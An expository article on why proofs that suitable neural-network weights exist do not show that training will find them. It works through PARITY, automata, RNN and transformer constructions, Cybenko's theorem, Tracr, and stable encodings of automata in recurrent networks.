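# Expressivity proofs and learnability: when suitable weights exist for a neural network and training does not find them

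## Finite automata, neural networks and training

An expressivity theorem about a neural network states that some setting of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, computes a given function. Training, which adjusts the weights using examples, may not find such a setting. One example is PARITY, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) wrote down weights with which a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, computes PARITY correctly at every length. They then trained transformers with the same number of layers from random starting weights, under many settings, and none learned the task. Later constructions need fewer artificial features, such as the four-layer one of Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) in *Parity, Sensitivity,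 and Transformers*. However, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* that transformers trained on PARITY do no better than guessing on strings twice as long as their longest training strings.

### Finite automata and counters

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings over some alphabet. PARITY, for example, is the language of all bit strings with an odd number of 1s. A deterministic finite automaton is the simplest machine that can decide whether a string belongs to such a set. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) give the standard definition in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*: a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a transition function δ that takes a state and a symbol and returns the next state, a start state q₀, and a set F of accepting states. The machine begins in q₀ and applies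 δ once per symbol. It accepts the string if it finishes in a state in F and rejects it otherwise.

PARITY needs two states, Even and Odd. Even is the start state and Odd the only accepting state. A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 flips it. On the string 1011, the automaton moves from Even to Odd, stays in Odd, returns to Even and ends in Odd, so it accepts the string.

| Symbol read | State before | State after |
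|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | Odd |
| 0 | Odd | Odd |
| 1 | Odd | Even |
| 1 | Even | Odd |

The run ends in Odd, so the automaton accepts 1011, which is correct because the string contains three 1s. The automaton stores one bit regardless of the string's length.

Some languages that look just as easy cannot be recognised by any finite automaton. The usual example is a^n b^n, the strings made of some number of a's followed by equally many b's. If an automaton with k states recognised it, two of the strings a, aa, aaa and so on up to k+1 a's would have to leave it in the same state, because there are more strings than states. Call their lengths i and j. If i b's were then added to both, the automaton would have to accept both or reject both, but only the first is in the language. Recognising a^n b^n therefore requires storage that grows with the input. A counter is enough: the machine adds one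 for each a, subtracts one for each b and accepts at zero, with a few ordinary states to check that no a follows a b. The textbook machine for such languages is the pushdown automaton, which *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs* (Stogin, Mali and Giles, 2020) describes as a finite automaton that controls a stack; a stack with only one kind of symbol works as a counter.

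The argument depends on n having no upper limit. If n never exceeds 20, a finite automaton with a few dozen states can handle every case by keeping a separate state for each count. Any finite set of examples is therefore consistent with some finite automaton, even when no finite automaton can implement the rule that generated them.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network resembles an automaton closely. It holds a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it once per symbol. In the simple version that Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, used (leaving aside a noise term), the update is

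hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is a vector that represents the t-th symbol, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The matrices W and U and the vector b hold the weights, which stay the same at every step, just as δ does in an automaton. After the last symbol, an output layer turns the final hidden state into a probability that the string belongs to the language.

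The architecture is the form of this computation, including its sizes and operations. A parameter setting is one full choice of numbers for W, U, b and the output layer. The same architecture can compute different functions with different parameter settings.

The hidden state is a point in a continuous space, so nothing forces it to settle on a few distinct values as an automaton's state does. Oliva and Lago-Fernández added noise to the update during training, which pushed the active units towards the extremes of their range. In a network trained on a rule about runs of a's and b's, the hidden states then fell into eight tight clusters. From any one cluster, a given symbol always led to the same next cluster, and merging equivalent clusters gave the smallest automaton for that language, which has five states. On the two languages where they tried it, networks trained on strings of at most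 100 symbols stayed correct over a million symbols.

Counting is harder for this design, because tanh keeps every entry of the hidden state between −1 and 1. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector without that limit, the memory cell cₜ. In the version that Butoi and colleagues trained, the cell and the hidden state change like this:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

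The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. The vectors fₜ, iₜ and oₜ are gates with entries between 0 and 1, which the network computes at each step from the current symbol and the previous hidden state. The forget gate fₜ controls how much of the old cell is kept, the input gate iₜ how much of the new candidate gₜ is added, and the output gate oₜ how much of the cell appears in the hidden state. Suppose that, for some entry, fₜ and iₜ are both about 1, and gₜ is about +1 on an a and about −1 on a b. Then that entry of the cell goes up by about one for each a and down by about one for each b, which provides the counter needed for a^n b^n.

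### Transformers

A transformer carries no state from one symbol to the next. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an embedding that turns each symbol into a vector, followed by L layers that transform the whole row of vectors and an output function that computes the answer, often from the last vector for yes-or-no questions. Each layer consists of self-attention, which combines information across positions, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that came in.

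Self-attention is a weighted average. Each position i produces three vectors by multiplying its current vector with three weight matrices: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The layer scores every pair of positions by how well query and key match, turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to 1, and averages the values with those fractions:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

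cᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢₙvₙ

Here d is the length of the key vectors and n is the length of the string. The fractions αᵢⱼ are called attention weights, but the network recomputes them for each input. Training instead adjusts the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. Language models usually add a causal mask, which sets αᵢⱼ to zero for every position j after i.

An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so without position information, unmasked attention would return the same result at the last position of 0111 and 1011. Transformers therefore add a positional encoding, a vector that depends on the position, to each symbol's vector. In theoretical constructions, Yang and colleagues allow this encoding to depend on the input length n as well. Practical models can seldom do this, because with a causal mask most positions have no access to n.

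PARITY is hard to compute by averaging. If every αᵢⱼ equals 1/n and the value is 1 for a 1 and 0 for a 0, attention returns the share of 1s, which for 1011 is 3/4. In a 1,000-bit string, 500 ones give 0.500 and 501 ones give 0.501, but the correct answers are opposite. Chiang and Cholak build on a lemma that Michael Hahn proved in 2020, which shows that changing one input symbol changes a transformer's output by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, so the margin between yes and no narrows as strings get longer.

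Layer normalisation, which most transformers apply in every layer, affects that margin. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is zero, this step can amplify a tiny difference to full size, and Chiang and Cholak used that to get around Hahn's limit. Real implementations keep ε above zero, so the limit holds for them.

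A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input is. A recurrent network takes 1,000 steps on a string of 1,000 symbols, whereas a twelve-layer transformer passes the string through twelve layers, as it would a string of ten symbols. A transformer therefore cannot run an automaton one symbol at a time in a single pass unless the string is very short, and must compute the answer in a more parallel way. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that one layer is too few for PARITY; two are enough. A transformer can take extra steps by writing out intermediate text and rereading it before it answers, which is known as chain of thought.

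### Training by gradient descent

Training starts from random weights. Butoi and colleagues drew most of their starting weights uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, in networks with about 64,000 weights. Before training, such a network gives more or less arbitrary answers.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the objective. Let p be the network's probability that a string belongs to the language. The usual error for one string is −ln p if the string belongs and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. A p of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69 either way. For a string that belongs, p = 0.99 gives an error of 0.01 and p = 0.01 gives 4.6. The objective averages this error over the examples and may add a penalty on the weights. Oliva and Lago-Fernández, for example, penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values.

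Calculus then supplies the gradient, which holds one slope per weight and tells how the objective would change if that weight rose slightly. Training moves each weight a small distance against its slope:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The factor η is the learning rate. Training repeats this step on small batches of examples, many thousands of times, until the error on a separate validation set stops falling. Each step depends only on the slopes at the current point, so it may move the parameters towards or away from an excellent setting that lies far off. In recurrent networks, the error signal must also travel back through every state update to the start of the string, and on the way it can shrink to almost nothing or explode.

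The training examples also limit what a network can learn. Butoi and colleagues trained each network on a fixed set of 10,000 strings of at most 40 symbols. There are about 2.2 trillion bit strings of that length or less, so the training set for PARITY contains roughly one in 220 million of them. Two parameter settings that give the same outputs on the training strings have the same training error, even if they differ on longer strings.

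The content of training examples matters as much as their number. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared training networks on PARITY with the final answer alone and with the running parity after each symbol. For each network, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded. With only the final answer, an LSTM needed 54 strings for lengths up to 30. Transformers needed 549 for lengths up to 10 and failed at lengths up to 30 even with about 16 million. Given the running parity, the same transformers learned PARITY for lengths up to 30 with about 11,700 strings.

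### Testing, and two separate questions

All of those figures come from in-distribution tests, which use fresh strings of the same kind and lengths as the training strings, whereas tests of length generalisation use longer strings. Passing the first kind of test is weak evidence that a model will pass the second. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, the transformers that had learned PARITY within their training lengths scored at chance on strings twice as long, whether or not training included the running parity. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) contains a similar result: a transformer solved PARITY up to the training length and failed beyond it, while two recurrent models generalised to 1,000 symbols.

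Butoi and colleagues tested their networks on strings of up to 500 symbols. The best of 40 transformers got 60 per cent of PARITY strings right, where guessing gives about 50. The best simple recurrent network and the best LSTM got all of them right, though many of their training runs did much worse. The researchers report these best scores under the heading "Expressivity". That is fair for the recurrent networks, since a trained network that succeeds is evidence that suitable weights exist. But the transformer's 60 per cent does not show that no suitable weights exist, because training may have failed to find them in all 40 runs.

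Whether suitable weights exist depends only on the architecture. One working parameter setting proves that they exist, while proving that none exist requires an argument that covers every possible setting, like the proof that one-layer transformers cannot compute PARITY. Whether training finds such weights can also depend on the initialization, the objective, the training examples and the step size.

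## What a proof that suitable weights exist says

Write T for an architecture, θ for a parameter setting and T_θ for the function that the network computes with that setting. Let L(w) be 1 if the string w belongs to a language L and 0 if it does not. In its simplest form, an expressivity theorem about L reads:

there is a θ such that, for every string w, T_θ(w) = L(w)

Because θ comes before w, one choice of weights has to be right on all strings of all lengths. Many published theorems put the length first:

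for every length n there is a θₙ such that, for every string w of at most n symbols, T_θₙ(w) = L(w)

If the weights may change with the maximum input length n, the claim is far weaker. There are only finitely many strings of at most n symbols, so a network with enough units can store the right answers in a table. This works for any language, including languages that no computer program can decide. The per-length form is therefore informative only if it also limits how fast the network grows with n.

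In *Theory of Neural Language Models*, the report of a July 2025 seminar, Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues try to make such statements precise. They define a transformer architecture by nine properties, including precision, depth, width, type of attention and number of chain-of-thought steps. They then consider a family of parameter settings, one for each maximum string length N, and ask how hard it is to compute the setting from N. Each setting must be correct on every string of length N or shorter. The fixed-weights form is the special case in which the setting is the same for every N.

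The fixed-weights form is the relevant one for length generalisation, because a training run produces one parameter setting, which is then tested unchanged on longer strings. If no single setting works at all lengths, no trained network can be correct at all lengths, even if good weights exist for each length separately.

Theorems about continuous functions have a third form:

for every function f and every ε > 0 there are a size N and a θ such that |T_θ(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x

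In this version the network depends on the tolerance ε, and nothing limits how much larger it must become when ε is halved.

### Resources that grow with the input

Even when a theorem fixes the weights, the way the network runs may depend on n. Barcelo and colleagues separate the two cases. For example, a transformer might keep the same weights for every input but do its arithmetic with more digits on longer inputs, or receive more blank tokens as n increases.

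Averaging over n symbols, as in the PARITY example, puts neighbouring counts of 1s only 1/n apart, so telling them apart takes about log₂ n bits of precision. That is 10 bits for a thousand symbols and 20 for a million, and no fixed number of bits is enough for every n.

Depth can grow too. One way to run an automaton in a transformer uses a layer for every input symbol. One resource can often replace another. Barcelo and colleagues describe a task in which the network must use a list of positions to pick out N bits from a longer string, then compute a parity from them. Three layers can do this with a width that grows like log N. Two layers can do it with a width that grows like N, and nobody knows whether they could do it with less.

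Running time is the resource readers most easily overlook. A transformer that writes a chain of thought can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, by writing one token per step. The weights are fixed, but a million-step computation takes a million tokens.

### Cybenko's theorem: existence by contradiction

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved one of the best-known theorems of the approximation form. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer, which compute

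G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + b₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + b_N)

Here x is a point in the n-dimensional unit cube, and σ is any continuous function that tends to 1 as its input goes to +∞ and to 0 as its input goes to −∞. The weights are the vectors yⱼ and the numbers αⱼ and bⱼ. Cybenko showed that for every continuous function f on the cube and every ε > 0, some sum of this form is within ε of f at every point of the cube.

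1. Let S be the set of all functions that such sums compute, for any N. Adding two members of S, or multiplying one by a number, gives another member. Suppose that some continuous function cannot be approximated by members of S. Then S, together with everything it approximates, is a closed space smaller than the space of all continuous functions.
2. The Hahn–Banach theorem, a general result about such spaces, now guarantees a certain linear rule Λ that turns each continuous function into a number. Λ gives 0 for every member of S, but not for every continuous function.
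3. By the Riesz representation theorem, Λ must be an integral against a signed measure μ, which is a distribution of positive and negative mass over the cube. A single hidden unit is a member of S, so ∫σ(y·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for every y and b.
4. Multiplying y and b by ever larger factors makes the unit steeper, until it is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. It follows that μ gives a total mass of zero to each side of every plane. Only the measure that is zero everywhere does that, so Λ gives 0 for every function, which contradicts step 2.

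Step 4 contained an error. In a short correction also titled *Approximation by superpositions of a sigmoidal function*, Cybenko (1992) thanked Raymond Melton for finding it and supplying a valid argument.

The proof does not construct a network or give values for N, yⱼ, αⱼ or bⱼ. The theorem holds only if the number of units and the size of the weights are unlimited. Cybenko pointed out that the paper had "focused only on existence" and suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

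The inputs to PARITY on n bits are the corners of the cube, so Cybenko's theorem guarantees that some network comes within, say, 0.1 of the right answer on all of them. Such a network is also easy to write down. It has n hidden units, and unit k computes σ(10(x₁ + … + xₙ − k + ½)) with the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Unit k is then close to 1 if at least k of the bits are 1, and close to 0 otherwise. The output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. An input with three 1s gives about 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and an input with two gives about 1 − 1 = 0. The total error is below 0.014 for every n. This proof also shows how large the network is, with n hidden units and offsets that grow to about 10n.

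A theorem can have both constructive and nonconstructive proofs. Cybenko cites constructive proofs of closely related results by Lee Jones and by Carroll and Dickinson, and his own earlier constructive proof for networks with two hidden layers.

The line between constructive and non-constructive proofs is not sharp. If a computer can evaluate f and σ to any accuracy, it can go through all networks with rational weights, in order of size, and check each one until it finds one within ε of f. Cybenko's theorem guarantees that this search ends, so in a weak sense it does yield weights, but it gives no bound on the search time or the size of the network. Constructive proofs are useful mostly for the bounds they provide.

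### Tracr: from a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions mirror the parts of a transformer. Elementwise instructions change the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward network does. Two other instructions together do what attention does. "Select" picks which positions each position looks at, and "aggregate" averages the values found there.

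One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are x. On the input xacx, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first sets a variable is_x to 1 where the token is x and 0 elsewhere, then averages is_x over the positions up to the current one. The compiler translates this program in six steps.

1. It turns the program into a graph, in which is_x depends on the tokens and the final share depends on is_x and the positions.
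2. It lists the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length beforehand.
3. It translates each instruction separately. The instruction for is_x becomes a small feed-forward network that works as a lookup table, and the averaging becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns these pieces to layers so that each variable is ready before another piece needs it. The assignment is always correct but sometimes uses more layers than necessary.
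5. It gives every variable its own directions in the vector that passes from layer to layer, so that variables cannot interfere with each other.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The resulting transformer passes along vectors with 14 entries. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x, and one holds the answer. One feed-forward network and one attention head do all the computation, and the other parts of the two layers do nothing.

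The compiler gives a constructive proof, for every program it accepts, that a transformer can compute the same thing. However, each proof holds only for the input lengths chosen in step 2, because the lookup tables cover only those lengths. The RASP program stays the same for longer inputs, but it has to be compiled again. The theorem is also about transformers without layer normalisation, whereas most real transformers have it.

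### What explicit weights add

Explicit weights can be counted, run and damaged, and Mejri (2026) does all three in *Differentiable Horn Programs*. A Horn program is a list of rules of the form "if these facts hold, that fact holds too". To find everything that follows from some starting facts, one applies the rules repeatedly until no new facts appear. Mejri's network does this by repeatedly passing a vector, with one number between 0 and 1 for each possible fact, through the same layer.

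The weights follow from the rules. For each rule, a fact gets the weight 10 if it is one of the rule's conditions and −10 if it is not. A logistic function turns these weights into numbers very close to 1 and 0, so a weighted sum counts how many conditions hold. A threshold then separates the case where all conditions hold from the case where all but one do. For a rule with two conditions, the activation is about 0.993 if both hold and 0.007 if only one does.

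With R rules and M possible facts, the network has 2RM + 3R + M weights, or about 656,000 for the largest program that Mejri tried. On four programs, each tested with 500 random sets of starting facts, the networks made no errors and needed at most 32 passes. When Mejri added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the weights of magnitude 10, all four networks still made no errors. At 2.5, accuracy on the largest program fell to 18 per cent, while the network for the smallest was still perfect at 3.

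The theorem holds only for a limited number of passes. A logistic function never reaches exactly 0, so each pass adds a tiny amount to the values of facts that do not follow from the rules, and after enough passes the network would accept every fact. Mejri puts the limit at 99 passes or more when up to 100 rules share a conclusion, and at more than 100,000 when at most ten do. These figures look somewhat too high, because the last step of the proof treats log 2 as less than ½, whereas the natural logarithm used in the formula gives about 0.69. Such a mistake is easy to find only because the proof contains numbers. The tests are unaffected, since they finished long before the limit.

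Researchers can also use constructed weights as a starting point for training. Lindner and colleagues froze the weights of their compiled network for computing the share of x's and trained only a projection that compresses its 14-entry vectors into fewer dimensions. Six dimensions were enough for practically the same accuracy. On a sorting program, the compressed network was nearly always right but stored one variable differently from the compiled original.

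The result is still only that some setting of the weights works, and the proof involves no training examples, objective or search. Lindner and colleagues call their compiled models configurations that "could, in principle, be learned", but they prove only that the architecture contains them. The compiled models also differ from trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Tracr's transformers use only hard attention, which looks at selected positions and ignores the rest, and that later researchers had to translate them to get weights distributed like those that gradient descent produces.

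Recent papers that prove expressivity theorems often state this limit themselves. Mejri writes that "expressivity is a necessary but not sufficient condition for learnability" and adds that gradient descent on Horn programs ended far from the constructed weights. Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, gives explicit networks whose outputs form shapes with any desired number of holes in each dimension. For example, d inputs, 3d + 2 hidden units and d + 1 outputs are enough for a shape with the same holes as a d-dimensional sphere. Beshkov notes that the construction proves such a network exists, "not that it is consistently reachable through algorithms such as gradient descent".

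### Explicit weights that need unlimited precision

Some proofs give every weight of a network that nobody could run as intended. The classic example is the simulation of Turing machines by recurrent networks. *Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) uses just under 100,000 units, and its network is exponentially slower than the machine it simulates. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann, 1992) uses about 1,000 units, and its running time is proportional to the machine's. The 1995 journal version, by Siegelmann and Sontag, uses 886 units and simulates each step of the machine in one step of the network.

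Kilian (1993) describes a result in which a single choice of weights works for all Turing machines, and the initial state of the units determines which machine the network simulates.

The network stores a stack of symbols in the digits of one number. Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2023) explain this in decimal notation in *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*. A 0 on the stack becomes the digit 1 and a 1 becomes the digit 3, with the top of the stack in the first decimal place. A stack that holds 0, 1, 1 from bottom to top is the number 0.331. To push a 0, the network divides by ten and adds 0.1, which gives 0.1331. To remove a 1 from the top of 0.331, it multiplies by ten and subtracts 3, which leaves 0.31. The network can read the top symbol by computing 10x − 2 and limiting the result to the range from 0 to 1, which gives exactly 1 if the first digit is 3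 and exactly 0 if it is 1. Two such stacks, one for each side of the reading head, represent the tape of a Turing machine.

The proof is constructive, and all the weights are simple fractions. But a stack of 1,000 symbols needs a number with 1,000 decimal places, and ordinary double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16. The original construction uses base four, where each symbol takes two bits, so a double-precision number can hold about 26 symbols. Each removal from the stack also multiplies rounding errors by ten (or by four in base four). An error in the twentieth decimal place has no effect until the network has removed nineteen symbols, and then it corrupts the next one.

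With any fixed number of bits per unit, a recurrent network has a finite number of hidden states and is therefore a finite automaton. At 64 bits, 886 units allow up to 2⁵⁶⁷⁰⁴ states. Because this number is so large, Nowak and colleagues consider rational arithmetic a reasonable idealisation, and they regard the running time as the less realistic assumption. According to *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017), the network in the original construction first encodes the whole input in its state and then takes as much time as the machine needs to compute the answer. The recurrent networks used for language processing stop as soon as they have read the last symbol.

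However, the number of states is a poor guide to how well a network withstands rounding. An automaton of that size could exist without this particular network working as one. Mejri's network tolerates noise as large as a fifth of its main weights, whereas the tolerance of a stack stored in digits shrinks tenfold with every symbol added.

The chain-of-thought simulation that Barcelo and colleagues describe avoids much of the problem. Each written token records one change to the tape, and attention later finds the last change at a given place. Because the tape is spread over many tokens, the precision needed grows only logarithmically with the input length, provided that the number of steps is at most polynomial in that length. For the recurrent network, the precision needed grows in proportion to the running time.

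### Why impossibility proofs go further

If a proof shows that no parameter setting computes a function, training cannot find one, whatever the data, the objective or the number of steps. One of the seminar's working groups listed such impossibility results first among the ways theory could help people who build models, because they can stop researchers from spending time on systems that cannot work.

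The argument applies to a trained network only if the network satisfies the theorem's premises. Barcelo and colleagues list the premises of Hahn's result on transformers: softmax attention (the averaging described earlier), bounded position vectors, feed-forward and other per-position functions that cannot magnify small differences without limit, and a minimum gap between the outputs for yes and no. Under these premises, a transformer can solve only trivial problems. If one of them is dropped, the conclusion may no longer hold, as with Chiang and Cholak's PARITY network, whose layer normalisation can magnify small differences without limit.

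Impossibility theorems also tend to be about exact answers on all inputs. No finite automaton recognises a^n b^n, but one that rejects every string is right on almost all random strings of a's and b's. A limit on what a transformer computes in one pass also does not automatically apply if it writes out intermediate steps, although a few steps may not be enough to get past the limit. A single pass can solve only problems in TC0, the class solvable by threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. Barcelo and colleagues report a proof that the same limit holds when the number of written tokens grows only logarithmically with input length.

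An existence proof does not guarantee that training will find the weights. The seminar's working group on learnability studied a small case with two tasks. In "copy", the second half of each string repeats the first, and in "pairs", every symbol appears twice in a row. Four-layer transformers learned each task easily on its own. When the training data mixed the two, with a marker at the start of each string showing the task, "pairs" was still quick to learn but "copy" took about eight times as long. Most of the delay disappeared when training began with "copy" alone and "pairs" was introduced later.

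Suitable weights existed throughout, and the trained networks eventually reached them. Only the order of the examples changed. The group had not tuned the training settings for each task and listed poor settings as one possible cause, so the result is preliminary. Limited expressivity is still an unlikely explanation, because the group could sketch a two-layer transformer that solves an even harder combination of the tasks.

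### From "weights exist" to "training finds them"

An argument that starts from an expressivity theorem and concludes that a network will learn the function needs at least four further premises.

**The data single out the function.** The training examples have to rule out the other functions that the architecture can compute, or at least those that training might otherwise find. For example, Butoi and colleagues' training strings of at most 40 symbols fit both PARITY and a rule that matches it up to length 40 and outputs "no" for anything longer. Expressivity can make this premise harder to satisfy, because the more functions an architecture can compute, the more of them agree with any given set of examples. An architecture that can approximate every continuous function can approximate every continuous interpolation of the examples.

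Even if only one function fits the examples, the objective may include a penalty on the weights, and a setting with a few errors and smaller weights can then score better than one that computes the function exactly. Constructed weights are often large, because large weights make a smooth function behave like an exact yes or no. Mejri's largest network has 326,592 condition weights of size 10. A penalty on the sum of absolute values, such as Oliva and Lago-Fernández used, would be more than three million for these weights alone, before multiplication by the experimenter's chosen factor.

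Gradient descent has to get from random starting weights to some setting that computes the function. This need not be the setting in the proof, because many others may compute the same function. Choices that make a proof cleaner can make training harder. Mejri could have removed the time window, and made the network correct indefinitely, by replacing the logistic function with one that is exactly 0 for all negative inputs. Mejri kept the logistic function because the alternative has slopes that vanish at the boundary, which would leave gradient descent with little gradient to follow if the network were later trained.

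**The solution must survive finite precision.** Networks are trained and run with a fixed number of bits, and each training step moves the weights slightly. A function that needs exact weights or hidden states can therefore be lost even if training comes close to it. A constructive proof often makes it possible to check this without training, by rounding the weights it gives and testing the network. Mejri's network still works after rounding, but the recurrent simulation of a Turing machine fails once the stack is more than a few dozen symbols deep.

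## Weights set by hand to run an automaton

A recurrent network needs far less precision to run a finite automaton than to simulate a Turing machine, because it only has to distinguish a fixed number of states. The standard way to set its weights by hand goes back to Marvin Minsky. Setting the weights by hand is harder in a network that uses attention, even for an automaton as small as the one for PARITY.

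### One unit for each state and symbol

Svete and Cotterell (2023) write out Minsky's network in full in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*. The network has one unit for every pair of a state and a symbol. At any time, the unit for the automaton's current state and the last symbol it read has the value 1, and all other units have the value 0.

At each step, a unit checks whether the previous state leads to the unit's state on the unit's symbol, and whether the current symbol is the unit's symbol. It adds 1 for each condition that holds, subtracts 1.5, and applies a step function, which returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. The unit therefore turns on only if both conditions hold.

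PARITY has two states and two symbols, so it takes four units. Call them E0, E1, O0 and O1, where the letter is the state (Even or Odd) and the digit is the last symbol. The new values are

E0 = step(E0 + E1 + [0] − 1.5)

E1 = step(O0 + O1 + [1] − 1.5)

O0 = step(O0 + O1 + [0] − 1.5)

O1 = step(E0 + E1 + [1] − 1.5)

The values on the right are from the previous step. [0] is 1 if the current symbol is 0, and [1] is 1 if it is 1. The second line, for example, covers the rule that a 1 takes the automaton from Odd to Even. All weights are 0 or 1. The network starts with E0 on, but E1 would work equally well because the symbol in a unit's label has no effect on the next step, as the lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) point out. On the string 1011, the sums before the step function are as follows.

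| Symbol read | E0 | E1 | O0 | O1 | Unit that turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | O1 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | O0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | E1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | O1 |

The output layer adds O0 and O1 and accepts if the sum is above 0.5. Here it accepts, which is correct.

Two units, one per state, would not be enough in this kind of network. The Odd unit would have to turn on if the old state was Odd or the symbol was 1, but not if both were true. A weighted sum with a threshold cannot do that. The threshold must be at least zero because the unit has to stay off when neither condition holds. Each condition alone must push the sum above the threshold, so both together also exceed it. Splitting each state by the last symbol read avoids the problem.

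The same construction works for every finite automaton and takes |Q| × |Σ| units for |Q| states and |Σ| symbols. Svete and Cotterell cite a 1995 result by Piotr Indyk that a smaller number of units, proportional to |Σ|√|Q|, is always enough, and that some automata need that many. They also prove that this reduction isn't possible if the network has to reproduce the probabilities of an automaton that generates text, because each state can have its own unrelated set of probabilities.

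Svete and Cotterell subtract 1 instead of 1.5, which gives the same result with their step function. The sums are then always −1, 0 or 1, so the step can be replaced by the ReLU function max(0, x), which is common in practice. But ReLU does not correct errors. If the active PARITY unit once has the value 1.001, the extra 0.001 is added to the units of the wrong state at every later step. After about 500 symbols, those units add up to more than 0.5 and the output layer can no longer distinguish the two states.

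### Replacing the step with a smooth curve

Gradient descent cannot train a network of step functions, because a step function's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. The usual replacement is the logistic function σ, whose output is never exactly 0 or 1. A unit that should be off therefore has a small positive value, which feeds into the next time step. These errors could build up until the automaton's states become indistinguishable.

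*Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets* (Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues, 2000) shows how to keep the units' values close to 0 and 1. The method multiplies all the weights in the state-and-symbol network by a number H and sets the bias to −1.5H. The larger H is, the more closely σ resembles a step function. In the PARITY network, only two numbers matter at each step. They are the sum of the two units for the right state, which should be 1, and the sum of the two units for the wrong state, which should be 0. Both sums depend only on how many symbols the network has read, not on which symbols they were.

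| Symbols read | H = 4, right state | H = 4, wrong state | H = 7.18, right state | H = 7.18, wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.06 |

With H = 4, the network classifies every string of up to four symbols correctly. At the fifth symbol, the sum for the wrong state passes 0.5, and the network accepts every string of five or more symbols. With H = 7.18, the two sums settle at about 0.97 and 0.06 and stay there, however long the string is.

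Carrasco and colleagues calculated the smallest H for which their proof guarantees correct behaviour. This minimum depends on how many units can feed one unit on the same symbol. It is 7.18 for two units, as in PARITY, and 11.47 for ten. The proof covers worst cases that may never occur, so a smaller H can be enough. The PARITY network also works with H = 6, where the sums settle near 0.93 and 0.13.

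### Omlin and Giles's condition

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already proved a condition of this kind for a slightly different network. In their network, each weight multiplies the product of a state unit and a symbol unit. The product is 1 only if both units are 1, so it replaces Minsky's threshold, and one unit per state is enough. If symbol a takes the automaton from state j to state i, the weight from that pair to unit i is H. The weight from the same pair to unit j is −H, which switches unit j off, unless i and j are the same state. All biases are −H/2, and one extra unit indicates whether the automaton accepts the string.

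The proof follows the worst possible errors through time. Let x be the largest value of any unit that should be off, and suppose that all n state units feed into one unit at once. Let y be the smallest value of the unit that should be on. In the worst case, these values change at each step as

x → σ(H(nx − ½)), starting from x = 0

y → σ(H(y − x − ½)), starting from y = 1

The first rule is an S-shaped curve when plotted against x. If H is large enough, the curve has three crossings with the diagonal, where the new value equals the old one. Then x rises from 0 to the lowest crossing and never passes it. If H is too small, there is only one crossing, above one half, and x rises to it. The second rule works the same way in reverse, with y falling from 1 to its highest crossing.

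Let φ⁻ and φ⁰ be the lowest and middle crossings of the first curve, and γ⁰ and γ⁺ the middle and highest crossings of the second. Omlin and Giles proved that the states stay apart for ever if all these crossings exist and

φ⁻ < (1/n)(½ + φ⁰/H)

γ⁺ > ½ + φ⁻ + γ⁰/H

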